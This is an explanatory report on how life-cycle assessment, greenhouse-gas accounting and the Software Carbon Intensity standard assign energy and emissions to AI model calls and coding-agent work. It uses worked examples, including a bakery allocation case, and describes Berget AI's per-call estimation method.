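# Life-cycle assessment of individual software tasks and the energy cost of AI coding assistants

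## How life-cycle assessment and greenhouse-gas accounting assign energy to a unit of work

Life-cycle assessment (LCA) adds up the environmental burdens of a product or service from raw materials to disposal. Greenhouse-gas accounting is narrower and covers only emissions, which companies count for a year's business or for a single product. Both methods give a result per unit, such as kilograms of carbon dioxide per pair of jeans. Researchers, AI companies and individual programmers now apply them to software tasks. The unit may be one question to a language model or a day's work with a coding agent, an assistant that reads files, writes and runs code, and repeats these steps until the task appears done.

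Electricity meters measure the consumption of whole machines or buildings, not individual software tasks, and one machine serves many customers at once. Estimating the energy used by a single task therefore requires deciding which machines to count and how to divide their consumption among the tasks they run. Two careful analysts can start from the same meter reading and produce estimates that differ several-fold.

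### The four phases of an assessment

Two international standards from 2006 govern LCA. ISO 14040 sets out the principles and ISO 14044 the requirements. Portail Qualité's *Life Cycle Assessment* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, lists those editions and a few later amendments as current in August 2026. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Environmental Management* (2009), an identical national edition of ISO 14044, is open to read. ISO 14044 defines a product as "any goods or service" and gives software as an example, so its rules cover a call to a language model, although its drafters were thinking mostly of factories.

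A life-cycle assessment has four phases. In the first, goal and scope definition, the analyst states the study's purpose, its audience, the product it covers and the unit the results will refer to. In the second, the inventory, the analyst collects data on the material and energy entering each process within the study's limits and the products, waste and emissions leaving it, then scales these amounts to the unit. In the third, impact assessment, the analyst converts the amounts into environmental effects. For climate change, the analyst multiplies the mass of each greenhouse gas by its global warming potential over 100 years and adds the results to get a total in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e). In the last phase, interpretation, the analyst checks whether the data are complete and consistent enough to support the conclusions, and how much the results change when an assumption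 changes. In practice the phases overlap, because a gap in the data often forces the analyst to change the scope.

ISO 14044 has stricter rules for public claims that one product is better than, or as good as, a competitor. The comparison must use the same unit and equivalent methods for both products, include a full impact assessment and undergo critical review. Comparing watt-hours alone would not meet these requirements.

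*Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services* applies the phases of life-cycle assessment to one year of the image generator Stable Diffusion, from August 2022 to August 2023. The inventory covered users' devices, the networks, the web server, the machines that generated the pictures, and the training of every version of the model. The study converted this inventory into three effects: depletion of metals and minerals, global warming, and use of primary energy. The service's emissions for the year were 463 tonnes of CO2e, for 75 million visits and 150 million pictures. In the interpretation phase, the study found that users' devices and the networks caused 45% of the climate effect and more than 85% of the metal depletion, which a study of the data centre alone would have missed.

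### Choosing the unit and drawing the boundary

The functional unit is the quantified service to which all the burdens refer. Choosing a different unit changes the result, even for the same machines in the same year. The Stable Diffusion total of 463 tonnes of CO2e comes to about 3.1 grams per picture. It comes to 12.3 grams per request, because the service returned four pictures for each one, and 6.2 grams per visit, because the team assumed that only half the visits led to a request.

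The *Product Life Cycle Accounting and Reporting Standard* (the Product Standard) defines a functional unit by how much service a product provides, for how long, and at what level of quality. The standard comes from the GHG Protocol, a partnership of businesses, governments and non-governmental organisations that has written greenhouse-gas accounting standards since 1998. Ecolab, a cleaning company that tested the standard, defined the unit for its dishwashing products as clean and sanitised dishes from an automatic machine in a typical food-service site for one year. It calculated how much detergent, rinse additive and presoak this required, at 500 racks a day on 360 days, and counted the burdens of that amount. A cheaper detergent that left the dishes dirty would not have delivered the unit, because it would have failed the quality condition.

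The energy assigned to a software task depends on the unit of work. If the unit is one answer, a wrong answer counts as much as a right one, whereas the total for one solved task includes the energy used by failed attempts. Plociennik, Watjanatepin, Van Acker and colleagues (2025), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, note that people often prompt an AI system several times because the first result was not good enough, and argue that an assessment should count the repeated prompts.

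Manufacturers sometimes cannot know how their product will be used. A steel mill, for example, sells bars that may become bridges or bed frames. For such intermediate goods, the GHG Protocol lets the company use a simple quantity as the unit, such as a 100-kilogram slab. Providers of language models are in a similar position when they sell tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads or writes and by which providers bill. A footprint per million tokens can be correct but is of little help to someone who wants to know the footprint of a finished task. The Software Carbon Intensity standard, a formula for software, leaves the choice of unit to its user.

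The system boundary separates the processes an assessment counts from those it leaves out. ISO's *Environmental management* (2020), an amendment to ISO 14044, defines it as a boundary "based on a set of criteria", which the analyst has to state. Supply chains have no natural end (an oven needs steel, and the steelworks needs an oven), so practitioners use cut-off rules that let them ignore further inputs once those already counted exceed a chosen percentage of the product's total mass or energy. Mass alone can mislead, since a few grams of a toxic or energy-intensive material may have a greater environmental impact than a tonne of gravel, so ISO 14044 adds environmental significance as a criterion. An analyst may drop a stage only if doing so does not significantly change the conclusions, and must explain the omission. An analyst may also enter zero for missing data, if they give a reason.

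The GHG Protocol's Product Standard requires companies to count the materials, energy and services that become the product, make it or carry it through its life. They need not count capital goods such as machinery, overheads such as lighting and air conditioning, or corporate activities such as research and development. For a pair of jeans, leaving these out mostly makes little difference. For a model call, the capital goods are the servers, the air conditioning keeps them running, and a company could plausibly classify training the model as research and development. A provider that used all three exemptions would count little besides the electricity its machines use while handling the call.

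Studies of AI differ in what they count. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of 61 works, divides the life of an AI system into eight stages: making the hardware, building the data centre, preparing data, experimenting, training, adapting the trained model, using it, and disposing of the equipment. Most of the works covered training and, increasingly, use, but few quantified the other stages. Some researchers used "life cycle" to mean only training and use. In *Position*, which argues for full life-cycle assessment of AI models, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) note that published estimates of the water used to produce a language model's answers differ by orders of magnitude, partly because only some include the water that power stations use.

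### Dividing a shared process

Some processes inside the system boundary will also serve other products. Dividing their environmental burden between products is called allocation, and ISO 14044 gives an order of preference for handling it. The analyst should first try to avoid allocation, either by dividing the process into parts that each serve one product or by expanding the system to include the other products. If that fails, the analyst should divide the burden according to a physical relationship, meaning how the burden changes when the output of each product changes. The analyst may use another relationship, such as price, only when no physical one is suitable. The shares must always add up to the original total. If several methods seem applicable, the analyst must show how the results differ.

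A hypothetical bakery's oven uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day to bake 800 kg of bread, which sells for €2 a kilogram, and 200 kg of pastries, which sell for €12 a kilogram. Dividing the electricity by mass assigns 80% of it, or 800 kWh, to the bread, and each kilogram of either product accounts for 1 kWh. Dividing it by revenue assigns 60% to the pastries, which bring in €2,400 against the bread's €1,600. Each kilogram of pastries then accounts for 3 kWh and each kilogram of bread for 0.5 kWh, although the oven uses the same amount of electricity.

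Suppose the baker now reads the meter through the day and finds that heating the oven from cold takes 300 kWh, baking the bread takes 500 and baking the pastries takes 200. The baker can then assign 700 of the 1,000 kWh directly to the bread or the pastries, which is called subdivision. The readings also show that mass was a poor physical measure, since baking takes 1 kWh per kilogram of pastry and about 0.6 kWh per kilogram of bread. The baker now has to split only the 300 kWh warm-up, which serves both products.

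Under system expansion, the baker can report the energy used for the day's bread and pastries together, which avoids a split but gives no figure for a pastry. Or the baker can look up how much energy a bakery that makes only bread would have used for the same amount of bread (say 0.9 kWh per kilogram, or 720 kWh), subtract that from the day's total, and assign the remaining 280 kWh to the pastries.

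| Method | Bread, kWh per kg | Pastries, kWh per kg |
|---|---|---|
| All by mass | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All by price | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Metered baking, warm-up by mass | 0.93 | 1.3 |
| Metered baking, warm-up by price | 0.78 | 1.9 |
| Subtracting a bread-only bakery | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Each row adds up to 1,000 kWh. The pastry figure varies threefold between the first two rows but by less than half between the two metered rows, which is a good practical reason to prefer subdivision, as ISO does.

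Companies face the same choice. GNP Company, an American poultry producer whose case appears in the GHG Protocol's Product Standard, found that chicken breasts made up 16% of a bird's mass and about 35% of the revenue. It divided emissions by price, reasoning that demand for breasts drives the business and that about half the bird is inedible material of little value. However, dividing by price can assign different emissions to identical products sold under different brand names. Physical measures can also conflict. If a truck carries fruit and vegetables, the fruit may be 60% of the load by mass and 30% by volume. The right measure is mass if the truck reaches its weight limit first, and volume if it runs out of space first. For one pair of jeans, Levi Strauss divided the fabric mill's emissions by mass, modelled the sewing by minutes of machine time, and divided the warehouse's emissions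 by number of items and the shop's by floor space. Where no method is clearly better, the GHG Protocol advises trying several and, if the results differ, reporting the one that assigns the most emissions to the product under study.

### A share of the total, or the effect of a change

Each row in the table shows what part of the day's electricity is assigned to the pastries, which practitioners call attributional assessment. Consequential assessment estimates how total burdens change because somebody makes or buys the product. If the baker gave up pastries, the oven would use 200 kWh less, since it would still need heating for the bread. If the baker gave up bread instead, the saving would be 500 kWh. The two savings add up to 700 kWh, which is 300 kWh less than the day's total, because the oven would use that 300 kWh as long as the baker made either product. Consequential figures therefore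 do not have to add up to the total.

How easily an analyst can trace the effects of changing one output depends on the process. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Geographical, technological and temporal delimitations in LCA* separates joint production, where the proportions of the outputs are fixed, from combined production, where each output can vary independently. Chicken meat is close to joint production, because producing more breasts also produces more thighs. In combined production, such as in an oven, an analyst can avoid allocation by directly modelling what happens when one output changes. A server that handles requests from many customers is closer to combined production.

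The size of the change matters too. Baking a few extra pastries in a half-empty oven adds almost nothing to its energy use. A large and lasting rise in demand may lead the baker to buy a second oven, and the consequences then include manufacturing that oven and warming it up every morning. The same reasoning applies to electricity. An attributional study uses the average mix of power stations, while a consequential study uses the stations that would run harder, or be built, to meet the extra demand.

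The Product Standard requires the attributional approach, while the GHG Protocol regards the consequential approach as useful for judging policies and reduction projects. Plociennik and colleagues would prefer consequential assessment for AI, because AI creates new demand and changes how people behave, but they consider the method too immature for practical use. Nearly all published figures per prompt or per task are attributional, but readers tend to interpret them as consequential figures that show how much they would save by not sending the prompt.

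### Companies, products and the three scopes

The GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, in 15 categories including purchased goods and services, business travel, and the use and disposal of the products it sells. The GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard requires companies to report scopes 1 and 2 but gives them discretion over scope 3, which has its own standard.

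One tonne of carbon dioxide can appear in several companies' reports. When a gas-fired power station supplies a data centre that runs a language model, the emissions are scope 1 for the power company, scope 2 for the data centre's operator, and scope 3, under purchased services, for a software firm that pays for the model. The GHG Protocol treats this overlap as natural, since each party can reduce the emissions in its own way, and warns against adding up scope 3 figures across companies to get a total for a region.

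The corporate and product standards divide the same emissions differently. A corporate inventory covers one company for one year and sorts its emissions by who owns the source. A product inventory covers one product over its whole life, across every company that handles it. In principle, the life-cycle emissions of everything a company sells, plus items such as commuting and investments, should come close to its scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions combined. Hardly any companies calculate this in full, and the GHG Protocol does not expect them to. In February 2026, the GHG Protocol announced on its *Product Standard* page its nominees to a joint working group with ISO on a common standard, so the product rules may change.

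The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Guidance* requires most companies to report two figures for emissions from the electricity they buy. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based figure uses the contracts and certificates the company holds, and the residual mix for any electricity they don't cover. The residual mix is the average for power that nobody has claimed. Suppose a data centre uses 1,000 megawatt-hours on a grid that emits 400 grams of CO2e per kWh. Its location-based emissions are 400 tonnes. If the operator holds wind-power certificates for 900 megawatt-hours, and the residual mix emits 500 grams per kWh, its market-based emissions are 50 tonnes.

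The GHG Protocol describes both the location-based and market-based figures as allocations, because they assign the output of power stations to customers and don't trace the current that reached the building. Certificates used for the market-based figure must come from the same market as the consumption and from about the same period. These rules are under revision. Philip Lee's *An overview of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol Scope 2 Guidance Consultation* (2025) reports that one proposal would remove the option of using a grid average where no contract applies. The choice of method doesn't change the kilowatt-hours, which is one reason to state energy before carbon.

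### What happens in a model call

A model call is one request to a language model. A prompt, the message a person sends, may lead to a single call, or to dozens if an agent handles it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a provider keeps in the memory of accelerators, the chips (GPUs or TPUs) that do most of the computation. Training is the long computation that sets the parameters. Inference is the use of the trained model, and it has two stages.

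The first stage is prefill, in which the model reads the input. All the input tokens are available from the start, so the chips can process them in parallel. A model with 100 billion one-byte parameters needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about two quadrillion operations for an input of 10,000 tokens. The chips need to fetch the 100 gigabytes of parameters from memory only once or a few times for all these operations, so the arithmetic units stay busy.

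Decode, the writing stage, is less efficient. The model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips must go through the parameters again for every single token. An answer of 500 tokens means fetching 50,000 gigabytes. The arithmetic units stand idle for much of that time while the machine continues to draw power. This is why an output token usually takes more energy than an input token, and why estimates often have a separate factor for each. (Many current models use only part of their parameters for any one token, which lowers both sums without changing the pattern.)

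As the model reads and writes, it computes intermediate results for each token that it needs again for all later tokens. The server stores these results so the model does not have to reprocess the whole text at every step. Providers can also keep them between calls. If the next call begins with the same text, the server loads the stored results and skips that part of the prefill. Providers bill the reused text as a cache read, at a lower price than fresh input.

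Coding agents depend heavily on caching, because an agent normally sends the entire conversation so far with each new call. An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and adds 1,000 tokens before each further call will have sent about 2.2 million input tokens after 50 calls, of which only 69,000 were new. Multiplying all 2.2 million by the energy of fresh input would overstate the prefill energy many times over. Counting the repeated tokens as free would understate the energy used, since the stored context takes up memory and the chips read it again for each token they write.

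The last concept is batching, in which a server handles many users' calls together and produces one token for each of them per pass. This saves energy because the chips have to fetch the parameters for every step, however many users they serve. Suppose a server draws 6 kilowatts whether it serves one user or 60. With one user who receives 50 tokens a second, a thousand tokens take 33 watt-hours. With 60 users who each receive 30 tokens a second, a thousand tokens take 0.9 watt-hours. Each user waits a little longer, but the energy per token falls by a factor of 36. These numbers are illustrative, but the direction of the effect is well established; Fernandez and colleagues also find that larger batches lower the emissions per request. The energy of a call therefore depends partly on how many other people are using the server at the same time.

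### From the power meter to a figure per call

A watt is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour (Wh) is the energy used at a rate of one watt for an hour. A 6-kilowatt server uses 16.7 Wh in ten seconds. If 60 equal calls share that energy, each call's share is 0.28 Wh.

Even the narrowest sensible energy figure depends on where the meter is placed. *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services* reports a gap of around 20% in a Stable Diffusion experiment between an external power meter and software that reads sensors inside the machine, because the software covers only some of the components. Researchers without either kind of meter often multiply a chip's rated maximum power by the running time. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, the chips drew well below their maximum even when busy, so this method overstated their consumption and left out the rest of the server.

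A call's energy can also include a share of the electricity used by idle machines, which providers keep powered and ready for peaks and failures. Plociennik and colleagues cite evidence that idle time can account for more energy than use. If the provider in the example has one spare server for every two busy ones, and a spare draws 2 kilowatts, each busy server is assigned an extra kilowatt and the call rises to 0.32 Wh. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.2 adds another 20% for the building's cooling, power conversion and lighting. Each addition is legitimate, and together they bring the call to 0.39 Wh, about 40% above the first figure.

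Embodied emissions, those from making the hardware and buildings, need a rule for spreading them over years of use. Fernandez and colleagues propose a simple sum for the cost of one functional unit:

cost per unit = cost of the inference + (hardware time used × embodied cost ÷ hardware lifespan) + (cost of experiments and training ÷ all inferences over the model's life)

Suppose making the server emits 6 tonnes of CO2e and the server lasts four years. The middle term then gives each call about 0.008 grams. The electricity, at 400 grams per kWh, gives 0.16 grams, so the hardware adds about 5%. With market-based accounting and enough wind certificates, the emissions from electricity fall to nearly zero and the hardware accounts for almost the entire footprint of the call. The formula also fails to account for idle time. It assigns manufacturing emissions to each call according to the call's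 share of the server's whole lifespan. If the server is idle for a third of its life, a third of those emissions are assigned to no call, and the shares do not add up to the total, although ISO 14044 requires them to. Fernandez and colleagues describe the attribution of embodied costs as an open research problem.

A model call also has four features that the writers of product rules did not foresee. Many calls share one machine at once, and there is no obvious common measure for dividing the energy among them, as there is with the mass of bread. Calls have no standard length, so one may produce ten tokens and the next tens of thousands. Training uses a large amount of energy before the first call, and nobody knows how many calls will share it until the provider withdraws the model. Finally, the supplier often does not disclose what hardware it uses or how busy that hardware is, so the customer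 has to estimate energy use that a factory owner could read from a meter.

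## The Software Carbon Intensity standard

In March 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 21031, a carbon standard specifically for software. The text came from version 1.0 of the Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification, which the Green Software Foundation had issued two years earlier. The foundation is an industry group whose steering members include Google, Microsoft, Siemens and UBS. According to the foreword of ISO/IEC's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification* (2024), a joint ISO/IEC committee adopted version 1.0 under a procedure for existing specifications. The foundation released version 1.1 in October 2024.

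An SCI score is an amount of CO2e per unit of work:

SCI = (E × I + M) per R

E is the electricity the software uses, I is the carbon intensity of the grid that supplies it, M is a share of the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware, and R is the functional unit.

### The terms of the formula

In the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, E should cover all the hardware the software has reserved, including any it did not use. If the software runs in a data centre, E should also reflect the building's overhead, usually through its PUE.

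I is the carbon intensity of the local grid, in grams of CO2e per kWh. The ISO edition defines it as the marginal intensity, meaning the emissions of the power stations that would increase their output to supply one more kWh. The foundation's current text also accepts the grid average. Suppose wind and nuclear plants supply half of a region's electricity, and gas plants emitting 400 grams per kWh supply the other half and meet any extra demand. The average is then about 200 grams and the marginal figure is 400. Two teams running identical software there could both follow the foundation's rules and report electricity emissions that differ by a factor of two.

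Researchers disagree about whether I should be a marginal or an average carbon intensity. *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (2022), which scored machine-learning jobs with an early version of the formula, used marginal figures and described SCI as a consequential method. *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (2025) calls marginal intensity a poor metric for carbon accounting, where the average has become the norm because outsiders can verify it. With a marginal I, the formula also adds two different kinds of quantity, because E × I estimates the effect of running the software, while M is a share of emissions that mostly happened before it ran.

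The specification computes that share as follows:

M = TE × (TiR ÷ EL) × (RR ÷ ToR)

TE is the total embodied emissions of the hardware, and EL is the hardware's expected lifespan. TiR is the time for which the software reserves the hardware. RR is the resources reserved, and ToR is the total resources available. The specification uses the example of a device with embodied emissions of 1,000 kg and a lifespan of four years, or 35,040 hours. One reserved hour accounts for about 28 grams. To extend the example, if the software reserves 16 of the machine's 64 virtual processors, its share for that hour is about 7 grams.

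The formula from Fernandez and colleagues assigns manufacturing emissions by time used, which leaves the emissions for idle hours unassigned. SCI helps with this problem by counting reserved time, so a customer who rents a server for a day and uses it for an hour is assigned the emissions for all 24 hours. It isn't clear what "reserved" means for a model call, however, because when 60 users share a server in one batch, none of them reserves any part of it. The provider can apply the SCI formula to the server but needs another rule to divide the result among the calls.

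The specification suggests units for R such as an API call, a user, a transaction, a minute or a benchmark run. The boundary must include all supporting systems that "significantly contribute" to the software's operation, but the specification sets no percentage for "significantly". Systems and activities that might qualify include idle machines, backups, test pipelines, users' devices and the training of machine-learning models.

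Published scores are hard to compare because the standard leaves so much open. *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* used one training job as R. *DeCEAT* (2026), a study of language models that test software, used one prompt or test run as R and calculated the score by multiplying energy by a constant, with no separate term for manufacturing. *Measuring and Optimizing Energy Efficiency in ICT* (2026), a literature review, accepts SCI as a basis for comparison only where the unit and boundary are consistent. SCI is most reliable for comparing a program with its own earlier version. For this comparison, the specification requires a baseline with the same unit, measurements and assumptions, so that only the change under study differs.

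### A rate that certificates cannot lower

The specification describes its result as "a score rather than a total". A total grows with the number of users, so a programmer cannot tell from it whether the code has become more efficient. If a service emits 100 kg a month for 10,000 users and, a year later, 150 kg a month for 20,000, its score falls from 10 to 7.5 grams per user, although its emissions rise by half.

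A score can fall without anyone eliminating emissions, although the foundation maintains otherwise. If twice as many people use a server that draws almost the same power either way, the score nearly halves while emissions stay about the same.

Carbon offsets, renewable energy certificates and power purchase agreements (contracts to buy a power plant's output) do not lower the score. The Green Software Foundation reasons that avoiding a tonne of emissions is not the same as emitting a tonne and then offsetting it. Its *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (2025), which came out of workshops on the AI version of the standard, adds that people optimise whatever a metric measures, so a metric that accepts offsets draws effort away from direct reductions.

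Wiesner, Lannelongue and colleagues give a more practical reason in *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* (2026). Engineers have no control over which certificates and contracts a provider buys, and these often bring the provider's market-based figure close to zero. A programmer who halved a program's electricity use would then see almost no change in that figure.

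The objection is that the rule treats a contract that helps pay for a new wind farm like a cheap offset. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed accounting framework for companies that buy AI services, lists both clean-electricity matching and the choice of region among the practical ways to cut emissions. SCI gives full credit for the choice of region but none for the contract. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) estimates that a training run of 1,000 megawatt-hours emits about 20 tonnes in Sweden and 700 in Poland. But Sweden's low-carbon power stations already existed before the run. When I is an average, moving the job there from Poland cuts the electricity part of the score by 97%, whether or not any power station changes its output.

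For an engineer comparing two versions of a program, the exclusion does no harm, because both versions run under the same contracts. For a customer choosing between two providers, it can hide a real difference. (Companies' own inventories raise a separate dispute over market-based figures.)

### Idle machines and sunk emissions

Cloud customers also struggle to fill in the formula because they cannot see the idle machines their provider keeps in reserve for all customers. Wiesner and colleagues cite an estimate of emissions from busy virtual machines at OVHcloud that is up to three times the figure from the provider's own method, which allocates emissions by machine size. In September 2026 they surveyed 50 providers. Of the ten that specialise in GPU or high-performance computing, the kind of capacity AI needs, none showed customers the emissions from their own usage.

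The hardware term, M, can also lead to bad decisions through an error known as the sunk-carbon fallacy. Suppose a company already owns two servers that can do the same job. The old one draws 300 watts and is assigned 10 grams of manufacturing emissions an hour, and the new one draws 250 watts and is assigned 40 grams. On a grid at 400 grams per kWh, the old server scores 130 grams an hour and the new one 140. Choosing the old server improves the score but emits 20 grams more every hour, because the manufacturing emissions of both machines have already occurred. Wiesner and colleagues relay the advice to leave M out when deciding where to run a job. M is still useful for deciding whether to buy or reserve hardware.

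Wiesner and colleagues propose starting from the total the provider reports. If a customer's estimates for its workloads add up to 60 kg and the provider reports 100 kg, the customer would divide the remaining 40 kg among the workloads, partly by energy use and partly by how much spare capacity each requires. The scores would then add up to the reported total, as shares do in an attributional assessment. The researchers consider today's provider reports too coarse for this to work yet.

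### The extension for AI

The Green Software Foundation ratified an extension, SCI for AI, in December 2025. The foundation's *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?* reports that more than 20 organisations took part in the workshops and that the work took 11 months from proposal to ratification. The extension keeps the formula and sets two boundaries, based on who can reduce which emissions.

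The provider boundary applies to those who build a model and covers planning, collecting and cleaning data, generating synthetic data, training, evaluation, optimisation and integration. Its unit is one floating-point operation (a single step of arithmetic), one training token or one parameter. The consumer boundary applies to those who run or use a model and covers the servers that answer requests, the software that coordinates them, monitoring, storage, the user's side of the application and connections to other tools. Its unit is a token for a language model, an image for an image generator, and one execution of a workflow for an agent. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* calls on providers to disclose scores for both boundaries.

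This split avoids the hardest allocation problem, which is deciding what share of training emissions to assign to each answer. The workshop report had proposed counting training as embodied emissions and called for a clear method of dividing them. Under the two boundaries, training counts only toward the provider score, which uses units such as grams per parameter. The consumer score, in grams per token, excludes training, and a consumer cannot add the two scores without a conversion factor.

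The provider units can also leave a score almost unchanged when energy use rises. Doubling a model's parameters while keeping the same training data roughly doubles the training energy, so the score per parameter stays about the same. Each later call to the larger model will usually take more energy too.

A coding agent can fall under two of the consumer units because it is both a language model and an agent. The workflow is closer to what the user wants, but its boundary is harder to draw because an agent may start builds, tests and other services that are not AI. According to the workshop report, accountability for such chains of services is still in the early stages of exploration.

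The Green Software Foundation lists the extension as ratified and ready to use, but also invites public review. It planned to submit the extension to ISO in the second quarter of 2026, according to the timeline in *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*. The existing ISO standard, ISO/IEC 21031:2024, covers only the base formula. The foundation acknowledges that scores are self-reported and need not be independently verified, that hardware makers rarely publish the data needed to calculate M, and that the units and boundaries may still change.

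### ETSI's life-cycle guidelines

ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, took a different approach. Its *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (ES 204 135, 2026) applies full life-cycle assessment to AI systems. ETSI wrote it jointly with a study group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), whose equivalent text is Recommendation ITU-T L.1801. The final draft went to ETSI's members for a vote in April 2026.

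ETSI expects a more detailed functional unit than SCI requires. The unit must name a function and a quantity, and the analyst should also state the quality. The example for text generation is a given number of prompt tokens, generated tokens and "thinking" tokens, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. Separate counts are more informative than a single total because a model usually uses more energy to write a token than to read one. The example doesn't include quality because, according to an annex, it is unclear whether good text means readable, grammatical, interesting or free of invented facts. Quality is easier to define for code, since a team can require that the code pass certain tests or that a reviewer accept it.

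The boundary can run from raw materials to disposal. The production stage includes hardware manufacturing and initial training, and the use stage includes answering requests and any continuous learning. The analyst must report the impact of training separately and, for a model that serves many purposes, divide it by the estimated volume of use and the number of models derived from the original. Each call is therefore assigned a share of the training impact, although ETSI warns that the volume of use is hard to estimate while it keeps growing. Climate change is the only compulsory impact category, but ETSI recommends adding others, such as water and minerals.

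ETSI and the Green Software Foundation give opposite instructions on which electricity data to use. ETSI prefers market-based data and uses the grid average where they are unavailable.

ETSI also provides a way to study what happens after the AI gives its answer, which SCI leaves out. An annex maps the possible consequences of developers using AI to write code, including changes in how they test and debug, how long the finished program takes to run, and which products a company decides to build. The annex does not quantify them. For a program that runs millions of times, a small change in running time could change electricity use by more than the total used to write the program.

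### One month of coding, three scores

The following example uses invented inputs. A team uses a coding agent on the server from the previous section, which draws 6 kilowatts. Manufacturing it emitted 6 tonnes of CO2e. The server has eight accelerators and a lifespan of 35,040 hours. In March, the team's calls use the equivalent of one accelerator for 200 hours, including a share of idle time. The data centre has a PUE of 1.2, and the grid emits 400 grams of CO2e per kWh.

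- E = 200 hours × 6 kW ÷ 8 × 1.2 = 180 kWh
- E × I = 180 × 0.4 = 72 kg
- M = 6,000 kg × (200 ÷ 35,040) × (1 ÷ 8) = 4.3 kg

The total for March is 76.3 kg. In April, the team gives the agent longer tasks and lets it work alone. The team sends half as many prompts, but the agent rereads its growing context at every step, so the number of tokens doubles. Most of the extra tokens are cache reads, which take little compute, so accelerator time rises only to 280 hours. In May, the team plans the work first, gives the agent only the files it needs and sends short corrections. The number of tokens falls to half the March level, and accelerator time falls to 144 hours.

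| | March | April: long runs | May: planned work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, millions | 600 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Prompts | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Merged changes | 400 | 440 | 400 |
| Total, kg CO2e | 76.3 | 106.8 | 54.9 |
| Grams per million tokens | 127 | 89 | 183 |
| Grams per prompt | 38 | 107 | 46 |
| Grams per merged change | 191 | 243 | 137 |

The score per million tokens was best in April and worst in May, the reverse of the order by total emissions. A team that managed its footprint by this score would adopt its April habits and emit 40% more than in March. The score per prompt was worse in both April and May than in March, although total emissions rose in April and fell in May. Only the score per merged change, meaning a change the team has accepted into its shared code, moved in the same direction as total emissions.

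A merged change is a better unit because it is closer to what the team wants from the tool, but it has no fixed size. If the team had split every change in March into two, the score would have fallen from 191 grams to 95 with no difference in the code or the electricity. Splitting changes to lower the score would be harder if the team counted only those that met a quality condition of the kind ETSI asks for, such as closing an issue and staying in the code for a month. The choice of unit also affects the boundary. Producing a token uses only the model's servers, but producing a merged change also uses test runs and the developers' laptops, which this example leaves out.

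The electricity rule affects the result more than any of the team's habits. If the provider had certificates for all its power and the calculation were market-based, the March figure would drop from 191 grams per merged change to 11, all from manufacturing the server. ETSI's method would then add a share of the emissions from training.

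## Berget AI's accounting of each model call on a shared server

Berget AI, a Swedish company founded in 2024, runs open AI models on its own servers and sells access to them. Its customers can track the estimated emissions of each call. In October 2026 the company released its estimation method as open-source code. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) lists researchers from the Stockholm Environment Institute and two technology non-profits, WattTime and Klimatkollen, as partners. Berget AI has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells computing on Sweden's low-carbon grid and hopes buyers will compare providers by emissions.

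The method follows SCI for AI and uses its consumer boundary. It counts electricity, cooling and hardware, and leaves out networks, users' devices and training. Berget AI excludes training because developers report those figures themselves and they vary by 50% in either direction. The standard's unit for a language model is a token, but Berget AI reports grams per call.

### What the company meters and what it models

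Berget AI owns its servers, so it can meter their electricity, but no meter shows the energy of a single call. According to Berget AI's *We open source our CO₂ emissions*, which sets out the full method, a call's footprint depends mainly on how many seconds it occupies the accelerators and how many other users share them. The software estimates each call's share of accelerator time and calculates the footprint from that.

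The estimate starts with the size of the model. The accelerators' memory has to hold the model's parameters, plus about 20% more for stored context. The open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, it would need 1,680 gigabytes including context, or at least six accelerators with 288 gigabytes each. Gemma 4 31B, with 31 billion parameters, fits on one. For the same short question, Berget AI calculates about 370 milligrams of CO2 with Kimi K3 and 42 with Gemma, mostly because the larger model occupies more hardware.

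The estimated time rises with the square root of the number of tokens, and increases slightly further when more than eight users share the server. The estimate is lower for cached input, and Berget AI puts the direct saving at around 10%. The energy of cache reads matters much more for coding agents. The square root is a rough approximation. On a real server, writing four times as many tokens takes four times as many passes through the model, but the estimated time for a 40,000-token call is only twice that for a 10,000-token call. A customer who split the long call into four short ones would therefore double the estimate.

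The method then adds the power that machines draw while idle. Over seven days on a production server, Berget AI measured about 236 watts for each idle Nvidia B300 accelerator. It spreads this standby energy over the calls by dividing it by the share of time the machine is busy. Assuming a company's private server is busy 10% of the time and a shared server 70%, a call on the private server carries seven times as much standby energy as one on the shared server. For one example request, the total is 70 milligrams on the private server, 43 on the shared server and 42 on a very large provider's server, which is assumed to be busy 90% of the time.

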